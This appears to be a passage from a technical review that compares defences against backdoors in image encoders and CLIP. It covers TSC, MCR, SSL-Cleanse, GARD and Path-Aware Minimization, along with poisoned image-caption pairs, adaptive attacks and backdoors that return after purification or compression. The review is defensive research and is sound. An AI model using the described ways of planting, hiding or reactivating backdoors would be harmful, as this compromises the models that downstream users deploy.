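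| ImageNet100, STL10 | 74.96 / 17.27 | 72.05 / 3.37 | 69.47 / 1.43 | 70.24 / 12.33 |
| ImageNet100, GTSRB | 63.58 / 68.20 | 60.73 / 1.62 | 61.85 / 5.41 | 60.85 / 50.41 |
| ImageNet100, SVHN | 56.73 / 90.77 | 54.39 / 1.21 | 53.70 / 10.04 | 56.27 / 52.77 |

The strongest evidence for TSC is in the first and last rows, where the ASR fell from above 90% to below 4%. Several of the other attacks were weak even without a defence. MCR's only two successes were on STL10, where the undefended ASR was just 25.60% and 17.27%.

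CTRL was at a disadvantage on the other datasets because its poisoned images link the trigger to a class that a later task may not contain. Li and colleagues therefore measured only how much the trigger lowered accuracy on those datasets. A SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 55.7% on clean images and 20.5% on images with the trigger.

To measure ASR on these tasks, Peng and colleagues added the target class to datasets that lacked it. For instance, the SVHN task for the CIFAR-10 encoder included photos of airplanes among the house numbers. For ImageNet100, the target class was tench, a fish. They list STL10 as already containing tench, but STL10 has no fish class, so it is unclear what the 17.27% measures.

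The paper gives conflicting poisoning rates for these encoders, 5% in the results table and 0.5% in the description of the setup. This matters because TSC needed more rounds at low poisoning rates in the classifier experiments. If the true rate was 5%, the experiments don't show how well two rounds would work at 0.5%.

An attacker using CTRL can also strengthen the trigger after training. On an unrepaired CIFAR-10 encoder, Li and colleagues raised the ASR from 36% to 99% by making the trigger five times stronger in the test images than in the poisoned training images. It would be useful to test the repaired encoders with stronger triggers, because a backdoor that seems removed at one strength might still work at a higher one.

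### Reconstructing a trigger from features

*SSL-Cleanse* (2023) adapts Neural Cleanse's trigger search to encoders. An encoder has no classes to search through, but a trigger causes it to produce similar features for unrelated images. SSL-Cleanse reconstructs the trigger from these features, then trains the encoder to stop responding to it, using clusters of features in place of classes. The defender doesn't need labelled images or to know what task the encoder will later be used for.

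Searching for the trigger after attaching a classifier seems less effective. Jia and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse couldn't detect BadEncoder backdoors in classifiers built on the encoders. Neural Cleanse also failed in every trial against CTRL. Its average anomaly score was 0.72, and a score above 2 indicates a backdoor.

SSL-Cleanse had the lower ASR in ten of the 14 settings in the two tables, and TSC had the higher ACC in ten. The average differences were 0.3 percentage points in ASR and 0.8 in ACC, which are too small to rank the methods without repeated runs.

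The choice of attacks may have helped SSL-Cleanse match TSC. BadEncoder and CTRL both apply the same trigger to every image, so SSL-Cleanse has only one pattern to reconstruct. An encoder attack with a different trigger for each image, like the Input-aware attack on classifiers, would probably be harder for SSL-Cleanse. TSC doesn't look for a pattern, so it might have an advantage there.

Alternatively, extra training on clean images may account for much of the effect of both methods. SSL-Cleanse lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points on encoders without triggers, whereas Neural Cleanse identified unpoisoned classifiers as clean and left them unchanged. Either the detection step in SSL-Cleanse wrongly flagged clean encoders, or the researchers ran the repair regardless of the detection result.

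TSC is easier to adapt to other training methods than SSL-Cleanse, whose unlearning step depends on SimCLR. Peng and colleagues therefore did not test SSL-Cleanse on CLIP.

### Label-based defences applied to encoders

Peng and colleagues also attached classifiers to the encoders with BadEncoder backdoors and applied I-BAU or SAU to each encoder-classifier pair, using 5% of each task's labelled training images. Both methods reduced the ASR but also greatly reduced ACC. For the CIFAR-10 encoder on STL10, ACC fell from 76.7% to 30.1% with I-BAU and 21.5% with SAU, compared with 71.1% for TSC.

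The least damaging result came from SAU with the ImageNet encoder on STL10, where ACC was 81.2% and ASR was 11.8%. With the same type of encoder on GTSRB, SAU reduced ACC to 10.8%. The ASR of 0.8% in that setting is weak evidence that SAU removed the backdoor, because the classifier barely worked. I-BAU also missed the 15% threshold in two of the six settings.

A shortage of labelled images may explain part of the damage. STL10 has only 5,000 labelled training images, so 5% is 250, about 25 per class. But 5% of SVHN is more than 3,600 images, and I-BAU still lowered ACC with the CIFAR-10 encoder from 63.1% to 43.4%, while SAU lowered it to 24.1%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the adversarial training in these methods harms the features the encoder learned without labels. They kept the settings from the classifier experiments, so gentler ones might do less harm.

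Ordinary fine-tuning with labels preserves accuracy but can leave the backdoor in place. When Li and colleagues trained only a classifier on a CTRL-poisoned encoder, using CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 86.3% and accuracy was 81.1%. With the encoder and classifier fine-tuned together, the attack success rate was 71.7% and accuracy was 84.5%. Checking accuracy alone would have missed the backdoor, which still worked on most triggered images.

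## Experiments on CLIP, trained on images and captions

Peng and colleagues tested both repair methods, TSC and MCR, on a CLIP image encoder with a BadEncoder backdoor. In zero-shot classification, TSC reduced the attack success rate from over 99% to about 2% or less on five datasets, while MCR left it above 99% on all five. TSC needed about 120,000 captioned photos, and it greatly reduced accuracy on some kinds of image. When another group later ran TSC on CLIP, it failed to remove most of the backdoors.

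### Why CLIP is harder to repair

A defender repairing a CIFAR-10 classifier can use clean samples from CIFAR-10. But OpenAI has not released the 400 million image-caption pairs it used to train CLIP, so a defender repairing CLIP has to find a substitute. Any realistic substitute covers only part of what CLIP has learned, and training on it can damage the rest. The substitute also needs captions, which are a form of supervision.

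A model used for zero-shot classification is also harder to repair, because this use involves no training on the image features, so no later training step can weaken the backdoor. The repair can more easily damage accuracy, because the image features must still match the text features, whereas a linear probe trained after the repair can adjust to features that have shifted.

Later training can make a backdoor much less effective. In *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a BadNets backdoor had an ASR of 97.0% in zero-shot classification of ImageNet, but only 0.2% with a linear probe. *CleanCLIP* (2023) also reports that backdoors became less effective after supervised fine-tuning of CLIP's image encoder on labelled images.

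However, in Peng and colleagues' experiments the backdoor worked just as well with linear probes, with an ASR of at least 97.9% before repair. BadEncoder might still work with a probe because it gives triggered images the features of a real photo of the target class, which the probe learns to recognise. But Liang and colleagues found that a probe reduced BadEncoder's ASR too, from 89.0% to 1.4%, so the two groups' versions of the attack probably differ in some important way.

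*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) points out that larger systems typically use CLIP as a frozen component, and that defenders in this position lack the model's weights and clean validation data. MCR and TSC require both weights and clean data, so these defenders can't use either method to repair CLIP.

### The repair experiment

Peng and colleagues used CLIP with a ResNet50 image encoder and implanted the backdoor by fine-tuning the encoder on ImageNet100 with the SimCLR loss. The target class was "truck" for most tasks. Food101 (food photos) and VOC2007 (everyday scenes) have no truck class, so the researchers added truck photos from STL10. The paper describes a single backdoored encoder but lists "stop sign" as the target for GTSRB, so there may have been more than one.

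The defender had all of MS-COCO, which has 48 times as many images as the defender had in the CIFAR-10 experiments but is tiny compared with CLIP's training data.

TSC ran for two rounds at $t=0.25$. Unlike in the other experiments, there was no fine-tuning between rounds.

The paper's main text lists 200 epochs of training per curve, but its implementation details list only two. The lower figure is probably right because it comes from the more detailed description. If so, the repair would take much less computation than the main text implies. The four curves would process about 1 million images instead of 96 million, counting each photo once per epoch.

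Two epochs would also give each curve only about eight updates at Peng and colleagues' batch size of 32,768, or about 37 if each photo's five captions counted as separate pairs. The bend of each curve would therefore probably stay close to the midpoint between its ends. If realignment left the neurons in place, the network after one round would be about 94% the model it started from and 6% the reordered copy, plus a small change from training.

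Removing a backdoor with such a small change would be surprising but possible, since small coordinated changes to many weights can alter a network's behavior. Peng and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could run it with both settings and compare the results.

To reach the batch size on four graphics cards, the researchers added up gradients from smaller batches. For CLIP's loss, this is equivalent to using one large batch only if the program also keeps the features from all the smaller batches. Otherwise, it compares each image only with the captions in its own small batch, which makes the matching task easier.

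### Accuracy and attack success

The table gives ACC and ASR in percent:

| Use and dataset | No defence | MCR | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, STL10 | 94.06 / 99.86 | 91.51 / 99.85 | 90.25 / 0.88 |
| Zero-shot, CIFAR-10 | 69.95 / 99.39 | 62.51 / 99.10 | 41.59 / 1.28 |
| Zero-shot, GTSRB | 29.94 / 99.44 | 24.66 / 99.34 | 17.24 / 2.01 |
| Zero-shot, Food101 | 67.72 / 99.96 | 66.51 / 99.56 | 61.69 / 0.28 |
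| Zero-shot, VOC2007 | 71.22 / 99.92 | 70.09 / 99.12 | 75.08 / 1.45 |
| Linear probe, STL10 | 97.07 / 99.33 | 96.43 / 99.86 | 94.15 / 0.67 |
| Linear probe, CIFAR-10 | 86.36 / 99.98 | 84.36 / 99.45 | 79.31 / 1.32 |
| Linear probe, GTSRB | 82.36 / 99.40 | 78.22 / 99.21 | 72.42 / 5.32 |
| Linear probe, Food101 | 72.58 / 97.91 | 72.36 / 96.62 | 69.33 / 1.04 |
| Linear probe, VOC2007 | 76.07 / 99.83 | 75.47 / 99.92 | 78.42 / 0.34 |

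MCR failed in all ten settings, although it had removed BadEncoder backdoors from four of the six SimCLR encoders. The choice of loss may be one reason. The defender repaired the SimCLR encoders with the same kind of loss that the attacker had used to implant the backdoor, whereas on CLIP the attacker used the SimCLR loss and the defender used captions. Another possibility is that the fine-tuned copy at one end of MCR's curve had too little training to lose the backdoor.

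TSC lowered zero-shot accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on STL10 but by 28.4 on CIFAR-10, where the error rate rose from 30% to 58%. With a linear probe, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only 7.1 points. The repaired encoder could therefore still distinguish most CIFAR-10 images, but its features no longer matched the class names as well.

### The role of MS-COCO

Peng and colleagues suggest that these differences depend on how closely each dataset resembles MS-COCO. Accuracy rose on VOC2007, which has similar photos, and fell on GTSRB and CIFAR-10, which look different. They think CLIP may have forgotten features useful for those two datasets.

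This seems plausible, but the subject of the images can't be the whole explanation. VOC2007 fits this explanation well, since all 20 of its classes are also object categories in MS-COCO. But CIFAR-10 and STL10 share nine of their ten classes, and the loss on CIFAR-10 was more than seven times the loss on STL10. Their more obvious difference is resolution. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide and STL10 images are 96, so CIFAR-10 images look much blurrier when enlarged to CLIP's input size of 224. MS-COCO consists mostly of sharp photos, and training on them may have made CLIP worse at recognising blurry ones.

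A defender could test this by shrinking some of the MS-COCO photos, enlarging them again and including them in the repair. If accuracy on CIFAR-10 recovered, the problem would be easy to fix. Accuracy on traffic signs would be harder to recover, because the defender would need captioned photos of them.

The choice of images also doesn't explain why MCR and TSC had different effects, because both trained on the same photos. MCR lowered zero-shot accuracy on VOC2007 by 1.1 points, while TSC raised it by 3.9. TSC trained four curves instead of one, so longer training could explain both its gain on VOC2007 and its larger loss on CIFAR-10. Reordering the neurons could also have caused some of that loss.

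Peng and colleagues did not report results for a CLIP encoder without a backdoor, so it is unknown how much an unnecessary repair would hurt performance on their five datasets. Liang and colleagues ran TSC on unpoisoned CLIP, and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.7% to 56.4%.

### The missing comparison with fine-tuning

The most important missing comparison is ordinary fine-tuning on MS-COCO. Without it, the experiments can't show whether TSC's curves and reordering were necessary, or whether fine-tuning alone on the 120,000 clean captioned photos would have removed the backdoor.

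Other researchers have fine-tuned CLIP models with BadEncoder backdoors, but their results conflict. In *GARD*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used 500,000 image-caption pairs from CC3M, a public collection of web images. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the ASR of a ResNet50 encoder from 98.0% to 0.1%. Liang and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet50 encoder, but the ASR fell only from 89.0% to 53.2%. Different attack or fine-tuning settings could explain the difference.

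MCR's failure is only weak evidence that fine-tuning on MS-COCO was not enough to remove the backdoor. MCR's training used the same photos, but its network at $t=0.25$ is much closer to the backdoored end of the curve, so it could still have a backdoor that the fine-tuned copy had lost.

A fair comparison would be to fine-tune the backdoored encoder on MS-COCO with the same batch size, learning rate and total number of updates as TSC. If the ASR fell to a similar level, TSC would have no clear advantage against this attack. The fine-tuned encoder's accuracy on CIFAR-10 would also show whether the drop in accuracy came from training on the photos or from TSC.

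### Defences designed for CLIP

CleanCLIP is the usual baseline. It fine-tunes the model on clean image-caption pairs with CLIP's ordinary loss plus a second loss computed on images and captions separately. The second loss is meant to weaken false associations, such as the one between a trigger and the target class. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the target.

*InverTune* (2025) identifies the likely target class by finding changes to images that shift the model's predictions. It then reconstructs a trigger for that class and fine-tunes the model to remove its response to the trigger. PAR, short for "perturb and recover", is another fine-tuning method.

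GARD avoids guessing the target. For each clean image, it searches for a small disturbance that changes the image's features as much as possible:

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \big[1-\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the image encoder, and $\epsilon$ limits the change to each pixel. GARD also makes a second version of the image by replacing one square with a patch chosen for the same purpose. It then trains the encoder to give both altered versions the same features as the original, while CLIP's usual loss keeps images matched with their texts. The first version is meant to expose triggers that cover the whole image, and the second, triggers that are small patches.

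Wang, Cai and colleagues compared these methods on a ResNet50 encoder. The table gives zero-shot ACC and ASR on ImageNet, in percent. BadCLIP uses a small patch optimised by the attacker, and BadVision uses a faint pattern over the whole image.

| Defence and clean data | BadNets | BadEncoder | BadCLIP | BadVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.94 / 99.47 | 57.23 / 98.01 | 58.35 / 99.38 | 51.16 / 84.71 |
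| Fine-tuning, 500,000 pairs | 54.78 / 35.55 | 54.81 / 0.13 | 56.99 / 89.68 | 54.72 / 11.49 |
| CleanCLIP, 500,000 pairs | 52.74 / 21.95 | 52.34 / 0.08 | 52.38 / 19.97 | 52.81 / 28.74 |
| PAR, 500,000 pairs | 49.03 / 0.97 | 50.28 / 0.02 | 50.46 / 2.50 | 49.71 / 2.10 |
| InverTune, 50,000 images | 51.27 / 5.61 | 51.01 / 1.04 | 54.71 / 6.06 | 51.83 / 33.45 |
| GARD, 20,000 images | 53.35 / 0.11 | 55.76 / 0.01 | 54.88 / 0.03 | 53.97 / 0.05 |

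Every method in the table, including plain fine-tuning, removed the BadEncoder backdoor. BadEncoder is the only attack that Peng and colleagues tested on CLIP. The same fine-tuning left an ASR of 35.6% for BadNets and 89.7% for BadCLIP, so success against BadEncoder is weak evidence that TSC or any other method would work against other attacks.

The results also depend on the type of encoder. PAR reduced every ASR to 2.5% or less on ResNet50, but it lowered accuracy more than the other methods did. On ViT-B/32, a Vision Transformer, the ASR for BadNets was still 41.2% after PAR. Peng and colleagues tested TSC only on a ResNet50 version of CLIP.

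InverTune did worst against BadVision on both encoders, with an ASR of 55.7% on ViT-B/32. Wang, Cai and colleagues traced this type of failure to InverTune's first step, identifying the target class. They tested InverTune on two backdoors with the same target class, "banana". It identified the target correctly when the trigger was a small patch, but chose "screen" when the trigger covered the whole image. TSC doesn't try to identify a target class, so it can't make this mistake.

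### How much clean data these defences need

The table isn't a fair comparison because the methods had different amounts and kinds of clean data. Wang, Cai and colleagues also compared methods on ViT-B/32 using the same 20,000 ImageNet images for each. For BadNets, the ASR after CleanCLIP rose from 31.5% to 99.8%, and the ASR after PAR rose from 41.2% to 98.0%. The ASR after GARD was 0.1%.

This comparison changed both the source and the amount of the data. CC3M has captions, but ImageNet has class names, so the texts in the smaller set presumably came from class labels. CleanCLIP may have failed because it had fewer images, because class names are less informative than captions, or both. GARD's results are also not evidence that it can work without labels.

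Using ImageNet for the repair also makes accuracy look better, because the researchers measured accuracy on ImageNet. Fine-tuning a model with a BadCLIP backdoor on these 20,000 images, using only CLIP's usual loss, raised accuracy from 60.6% to 62.7% but left the ASR at 99.9%. TSC's gain on VOC2007 may have a similar cause, since MS-COCO contains the same classes.

GARD used the least data of the methods but still needed thousands of images. With 1,000 images, the ASR was still 14.6% for BadCLIP and 87.6% for BadVision. It fell to 2.1% and 15.9% with 10,000, and to below 1% for both with 20,000. Peng and colleagues didn't vary the number of MS-COCO photos, so we can't tell from their experiments whether TSC could work on CLIP with 20,000.

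TSC and GARD can't be ranked from the published results. Peng and colleagues measured accuracy on five small datasets, while Wang, Cai and colleagues measured it on ImageNet. The two groups also used different target classes and backdoored models.

### TSC in another group's tests

Liang and colleagues ran TSC alongside other defences on a ResNet50 version of CLIP. Their comparison includes CleanerCLIP, a successor to CleanCLIP that also varies the meaning of the captions. These are some of the ASRs, in percent:

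| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.0 | 64.5 | 17.1 | 38.8 | 93.9 |
| WaNet | 98.4 | 32.5 | 14.2 | 2.1 | 94.1 |
| BadEncoder | 89.0 | 53.2 | 15.2 | 32.7 | 84.3 |
| BadCLIP | 98.8 | 92.5 | 89.6 | 1.6 | 96.6 |

TSC's result against BadEncoder contradicts Peng and colleagues, who reported an ASR of about 2% or less in zero-shot use. TSC never achieved a lower ASR than plain fine-tuning on any of the 13 attacks that Liang and colleagues tried.

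TSC also kept the highest accuracy of the four defences in every case, which suggests it changed the model too little. The two-epoch setting could explain this. Liang and colleagues may also have implemented the method differently, since they describe it as retraining with "symmetry constraints", whereas TSC reorders neurons and does not constrain training in this way. Researchers proposing a new attack also have little reason to tune each defence for the best result.

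Even so, this comparison weakens the case for using TSC on CLIP. The original result comes from one attack and one type of encoder, and the only other group to report a test did not reproduce it. Someone would need to run the published TSC code on both groups' backdoored models to find out why the results differ.

Of the two methods designed for CLIP, CleanerCLIP did far better against BadCLIP in the comparison, but CleanCLIP did better against BadNets and BadEncoder. The BadCLIP result is consistent with *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), a review that recommends CleanCLIP as a first line of defence and describes CleanerCLIP as more resilient against sophisticated attackers.

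### Poisoned image-caption pairs

BadEncoder requires an attacker who controls the encoder's training. CLIP is also vulnerable to a simpler attack, because developers collect its training data from the web. An attacker can publish images that contain a trigger, with captions that describe the target class. Ordinary training on these pairs then moves the features of triggered images towards the text features of that class.

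Peng and colleagues didn't test TSC against this kind of attack on CLIP. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) tests a method for detecting backdoors on nine attacks with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned, including BadNets, WaNet, BadCLIP and mmPoison, an attack designed for image-caption data. Peng and colleagues used none of the nine in their CLIP experiments, although they used several in their experiments on classifiers.

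The backdoors might also respond differently to repair. CLIP learns a backdoor from poisoned pairs through the same caption loss that the defender later uses, whereas the BadEncoder backdoor was trained with a different loss. It is not known whether sharing the loss makes a backdoor harder to remove.

Liang and colleagues altered 1,500 of 500,000 image-caption pairs from CC3M, so their tests provide some evidence on poisoned pairs. TSC left the BadNets and WaNet backdoors almost unchanged. The result for mmPoison is uninformative because that attack succeeded only 2.9% of the time before any repair.

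Peng and colleagues tested only image triggers and a backdoor in the image encoder, but some attacks also tamper with text. CLIP's text encoder is a separate network, so a defender who suspected a backdoor there would have to repair that network too. Because it is a transformer, the reordering step would also have to handle attention heads.

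## Adaptive attacks and the return of removed backdoors

TSC withstood an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. However, TSC's own designers built that attack, and it did no better than ordinary ones. A low ASR also doesn't prove that a repair has removed the backdoor. In one set of experiments, which did not include MCR or TSC, five purification methods reduced the ASR to below 6%, but brief training with at most ten poisoned images restored most of it.

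### Attackers who know the defence

Most of the attacks in the earlier comparisons are older than TSC, so their designers couldn't plan for a repair that reorders neurons. An attacker can now read the paper and run the published code. They can try the repair on their own model, measure the remaining ASR, and release only a model whose backdoor survives. The attacker's main disadvantage is not knowing the defender's clean samples or the random choices in the repair.

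In 2020, Zhao and colleagues tested MCR against an attacker of this kind, who knows that the user will train a path and can use the same loss, but can't tamper with the user's clean images. The attacker prepares two models so that the backdoor works in every network on a path between them, then releases both. Zhao and colleagues report that MCR was still effective. It also withstood a similarly adapted version of an error-injection attack, which changes a trained model's weights directly so that it misclassifies a few chosen inputs.

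A likely reason is that MCR trains a new path on clean images, and that path need not follow the attacker's. But the test result did not carry over to Peng and colleagues' retest, where even ordinary backdoors survived MCR.

### The adaptive attack on TSC

Peng and colleagues use a similar idea against TSC. Their attacker controls the training and tries to keep the backdoor working along the path that the defender will build. The attacker trains networks across a whole region of weight space to respond to the trigger, including a copy of the model with reordered neurons, and releases one of them. ACC was never more than one percentage point lower than in the ordinary backdoored models.

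The researchers tested adaptive versions of eight classifier attacks, at a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 and 1% on ImageNet100, and of BadEncoder on SimCLR encoders. After TSC, the ASR was below 10% in all 22 settings. The averages below compare these results with TSC's results against the ordinary versions of the same attacks:

| Models | Ordinary attacks, average ASR after TSC | Adaptive attacks, average ASR after TSC | Highest adaptive result |
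|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifiers, 8 attacks | 3.7% | 3.3% | 7.3% (Blended) |
| ImageNet100 classifiers, 8 attacks | 3.6% | 3.5% | 9.6% (Blended) |
| SimCLR encoders, 6 tasks | 4.9% | 4.1% | 6.1% (GTSRB) |

The adaptive attack left a higher ASR than the ordinary one in only ten of the 22 settings, about what chance would give, so knowing the defence gave the attacker no measurable benefit. This could mean that TSC is hard to attack or that this attack was weak.

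Peng and colleagues' loss maps for the white-square trigger help explain why the attack failed. The attacker got a low poisoned loss along their own path, but TSC's first curve went through a different region, where the poisoned loss was much higher.

The researchers give two reasons for this. One is that the defender trains the curve only on clean samples, which steers it away from the region the attacker prepared. This is plausible, but the clean loss may also be low there, since the attacker trained on a mixture of clean and poisoned data. Clean training would then do little to move the curve away.

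The other reason is that several reorderings can satisfy the unalignment formula equally well, so the defender's copy may not be the one the attacker prepared for. Exact ties can occur because TSC compares the model with itself. If the best order moves neuron A to B's position, B to C's and C to A's, rotating them the other way gives the same total correlation, because A's correlation with B equals B's with A.

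The Hungarian algorithm returns one order for a given table of correlations, and an attacker with similar images could compute nearly the same table. The attacker's bigger difficulty may be that their own training changes the network after they choose an order, so the defender can compute a different order. A defender could make the order much harder to predict by drawing it at random, if random orders also remove backdoors.

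The test also leaves out some of the hardest cases. Peng and colleagues write that they converted all the attacks they had evaluated, but their tables contain no adaptive versions of SBL, SAPA, Narcissus or CTRL, and no results for CLIP. They didn't test adaptive attacks at a 1% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, where TSC needed the most rounds. The attacker also prepares only for the first curve of the first round, although the defender trains five more. The results are weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do, because they cover only one attack design, from researchers who had little reason to improve it once it failed.

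### Backdoors in flat regions

SBL, SAPA and Narcissus are designed to make backdoors harder to remove, though they were not aimed at TSC. Peng and colleagues say these attacks work by finding flat regions of the loss or entangling the backdoor with useful features.

In a flat region, the loss changes slowly as the weights move. Suppose the poisoned loss after moving a distance $s$ from the backdoored model is $\tfrac12 h s^2$, where $h$ measures how sharply the loss curves. At $s=1$, the loss is 5 if $h=10$ but 0.05 if $h=0.1$. A repair that moves the weights a short distance would disable the backdoor with $h=10$ and leave the one with $h=0.1$ almost intact. Entangled features create a different problem, because a repair may have to reduce ordinary accuracy to remove the backdoor.

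The table gives the highest ASR that four methods left on CIFAR-10 at any of the three poisoning rates tested for each attack:

| Attack | MCR | FT-SAM | SAU | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBL, white square | 91.8% | 89.1% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| SBL, Blended | 99.9% | 82.6% | 16.3% | 8.9% |
| SAPA | 100% | 82.0% | 3.3% | 7.4% |
| Narcissus | 86.6% | 27.9% | 5.8% | 14.5% |

MCR failed in all 12 combinations of attack and poisoning rate, and FT-SAM failed in 10. These results fit the idea that both methods stay too close to the backdoored model. They don't show that flatness was the cause, because MCR also failed against most ordinary attacks.

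TSC's worst result in any classifier experiment was against Narcissus at a 5% poisoning rate, as shown in the table. Unusually, Narcissus was harder to remove at a high poisoning rate than at a low one. The ASR after TSC was only about 8% at both 1% and 0.5%. This is possibly because Narcissus is a clean-label attack, so a 5% rate on CIFAR-10 means altering half of the airplane images. The network may then use the trigger and the ordinary features of airplanes together, which would make them harder to separate. An adaptive version of Narcissus would therefore test TSC harder than the eight adaptive tests that Peng and colleagues ran.

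### Relearning a removed backdoor

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested whether purification removes a backdoor or only stops it from working. They took purified models with a low ASR and trained them for five more epochs on 1,000 images, one to ten of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. If purification had removed the backdoor, these models should have learned it no faster than a model that never had one.

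The test had to use only a few poisoned images. Ten images of the patch trigger, for instance, would have raised even a clean model's ASR a lot, making it impossible to tell whether any of the original backdoor remained.

The researchers compared five purification methods. Three, ANP, I-BAU and FT-SAM, also appear in Peng and colleagues' comparison. The others were feature shift tuning (FST), an earlier method from the researchers' own group, and BTI-DBF, which reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to ignore it. The two controls were a model trained without poisoned data and "exact purification", in which a defender who knows the trigger fine-tunes the backdoored model on triggered images with their correct labels.

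These are the ASRs before and after the extra training, in percent, for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a 5% poisoning rate:

| Model | Patch | Blended | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.6 → 0.2 | 0.9 → 8.1 | 0.6 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 1.3 |
| Exact purification | 0.9 → 1.1 | 3.4 → 4.9 | 0.5 → 2.5 | 0.5 → 0.4 |
| ANP | 4.2 → 100 | 0.3 → 54.9 | 0.4 → 82.7 | 0.9 → 97.9 |
| I-BAU | 1.6 → 100 | 5.8 → 100 | 1.6 → 94.0 | 2.5 → 99.3 |
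| FT-SAM | 2.1 → 100 | 2.0 → 78.9 | 4.8 → 72.2 | 3.1 → 97.9 |
| FST | 0.8 → 100 | 0.8 → 99.9 | 0.6 → 85.5 | 0.4 → 90.4 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.1 → 100 | 0.0 → 99.8 | 2.5 → 68.6 | 2.6 → 100 |

The results are averages over three runs, and the gap between the purified models and the controls is too large to be noise. The initial ASR also did not predict how much of the backdoor would return. FST had some of the lowest ASRs before the extra training and some of the highest after it.

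Exact purification shows that a backdoored model can be lastingly repaired, but it isn't a neutral control because it trains the model directly to give triggered images their correct labels. This could make the trigger harder to relearn even if some traces of the backdoor remain. The model trained without poison doesn't have this problem, and it was nearly as resistant to the extra training.

An attacker could most realistically introduce the poisoned images when a user repairs a downloaded model and then fine-tunes it on new data from the web. An attacker who could poison enough of that data could install a new backdoor in any model, but traces of the old backdoor reduce the number of poisoned images needed. In the Blended test, one poisoned image among 1,000 was enough.

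### Reactivation without changing the weights

Min and colleagues also tested an attack that leaves the purified model unchanged. It adds a small, calculated disturbance to each triggered image, intended to affect the output as the extra training would have. On CIFAR-10, this raised the ASR by about 66 percentage points on average across the five methods. The disturbance had little effect on images without the trigger or on models that had never had the backdoor, so the attack seems to exploit remains of the backdoor, unlike an ordinary adversarial example.

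The researchers call the attack practical because it only requires sending images to the model. However, preparing it involves retraining a copy of the purified model, so the attacker needs those weights or a good substitute. Min and colleagues tested substitutes by preparing perturbations for one purification method and using them on models purified with other methods. The average attack success rate was 32.1%, so an attacker who guesses the wrong defence would still succeed on about a third of images.

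### The straight line back to the backdoored model

To find out why the backdoors returned so easily, Min and colleagues measured the ASR along the straight line from the backdoored model at $t=0$ to each purified model at $t=1$. They didn't train these paths or use them for repair.

The error on triggered images, scored against the attacker's target, has to rise somewhere on any line from a model with a working backdoor to one without. They conclude from a sharp rise that the backdoored and purified models are in different loss basins, but the position of the rise is more informative. For most of the purification methods, the ASR was already above 20% once the weights were more than halfway back to the backdoored model. With exact purification, it was still 2% or less at that point, and the backdoor returned only when the backdoored model made up more than 80% of the mixture.

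This suggests that ordinary purification stops soon after the backdoor fails, leaving a model in which a little training can restore it. It is also a reason to test TSC in the same way, since TSC deliberately moves back towards the backdoored model to recover accuracy. If both bends stayed at their midpoints and realignment left the neurons in place, one round at $t=0.4$ would keep 84% of the starting weights, and three rounds would keep about 59% ($0.84^3$). With the encoder settings, two rounds at $t=0.25$ would keep about 88%.

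Training moves the bends, so the real networks will differ more from the original than these figures suggest. Distance in weight space also doesn't directly measure resistance to relearning. Still, the calculation shows that a low ASR after TSC could have the same weakness as a low ASR after FT-SAM. Peng and colleagues don't report a relearning test for either TSC or MCR.

A researcher could easily run such a test by training TSC-repaired models on a small mixture of clean and poisoned images, then training an unpoisoned model that had also gone through TSC on the same mixture. The unpoisoned model would show whether TSC itself makes a network learn new triggers faster. For SimCLR encoders, the extra training would have to use poisoned images without labels, as CTRL does, and the researcher would first need to find a number of poisoned images small enough to leave a clean encoder unaffected.

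### Training away from the backdoored model

Min and colleagues use the line in a defence called Path-Aware Minimization (PAM). At each step, PAM moves the current weights $W$ a distance $\rho$ towards the backdoored weights $W_0$, measures the loss there, and uses the gradient to update $W$:

$$\min_W\ \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(f\left(W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\|W_0-W\|};\,x\right),\,y\right)\right]$$

The images $x$ include clean ones and ones with a reconstructed trigger, all with their correct labels $y$. A model can have a low ASR at $W$ and a much higher ASR a short distance back along the line. PAM trains to reduce the higher ASR, so it keeps changing the model after ordinary training would have stopped. MCR and TSC use a path to find a repaired network, while PAM uses it to check whether the backdoor would return if the weights moved back along the line.

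In the ResNet-18 experiment above, PAM reduced the average ASR to 2.2%, and the extra training raised it to only 4.6%. ACC fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the average ASR after extra training was 7.5%, and the ASR for SSBA was 14.3%.

These results probably overstate PAM's performance somewhat. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.5 for Blended and SSBA and to 0.9 for the patch and LC attacks, but a defender wouldn't know which attack they faced. The researchers suggest choosing $\rho$ so that ACC stays above a limit such as 92%, and report that performance changes little once $\rho$ exceeds 0.3. PAM also needs class labels and a usable reconstruction of the trigger, neither of which TSC needs on encoders.

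### Backdoors that wait for compression

Yang and colleagues tested LMR on a harder case, dormant backdoors that start working only after the model is compressed, for example by rounding its weights to 8 bits. A defender could repair the model, measure a low ASR even with the correct trigger, and still deploy a compressed version with a working backdoor.

Rounding can have a large effect if the errors all have the same sign. With 256 levels between −1 and 1, rounding changes each weight by at most about 0.004. If a neuron has 512 inputs, all equal to 1, errors with the same sign could change its weighted sum by as much as 2, while unrelated errors would typically change it by about 0.05.

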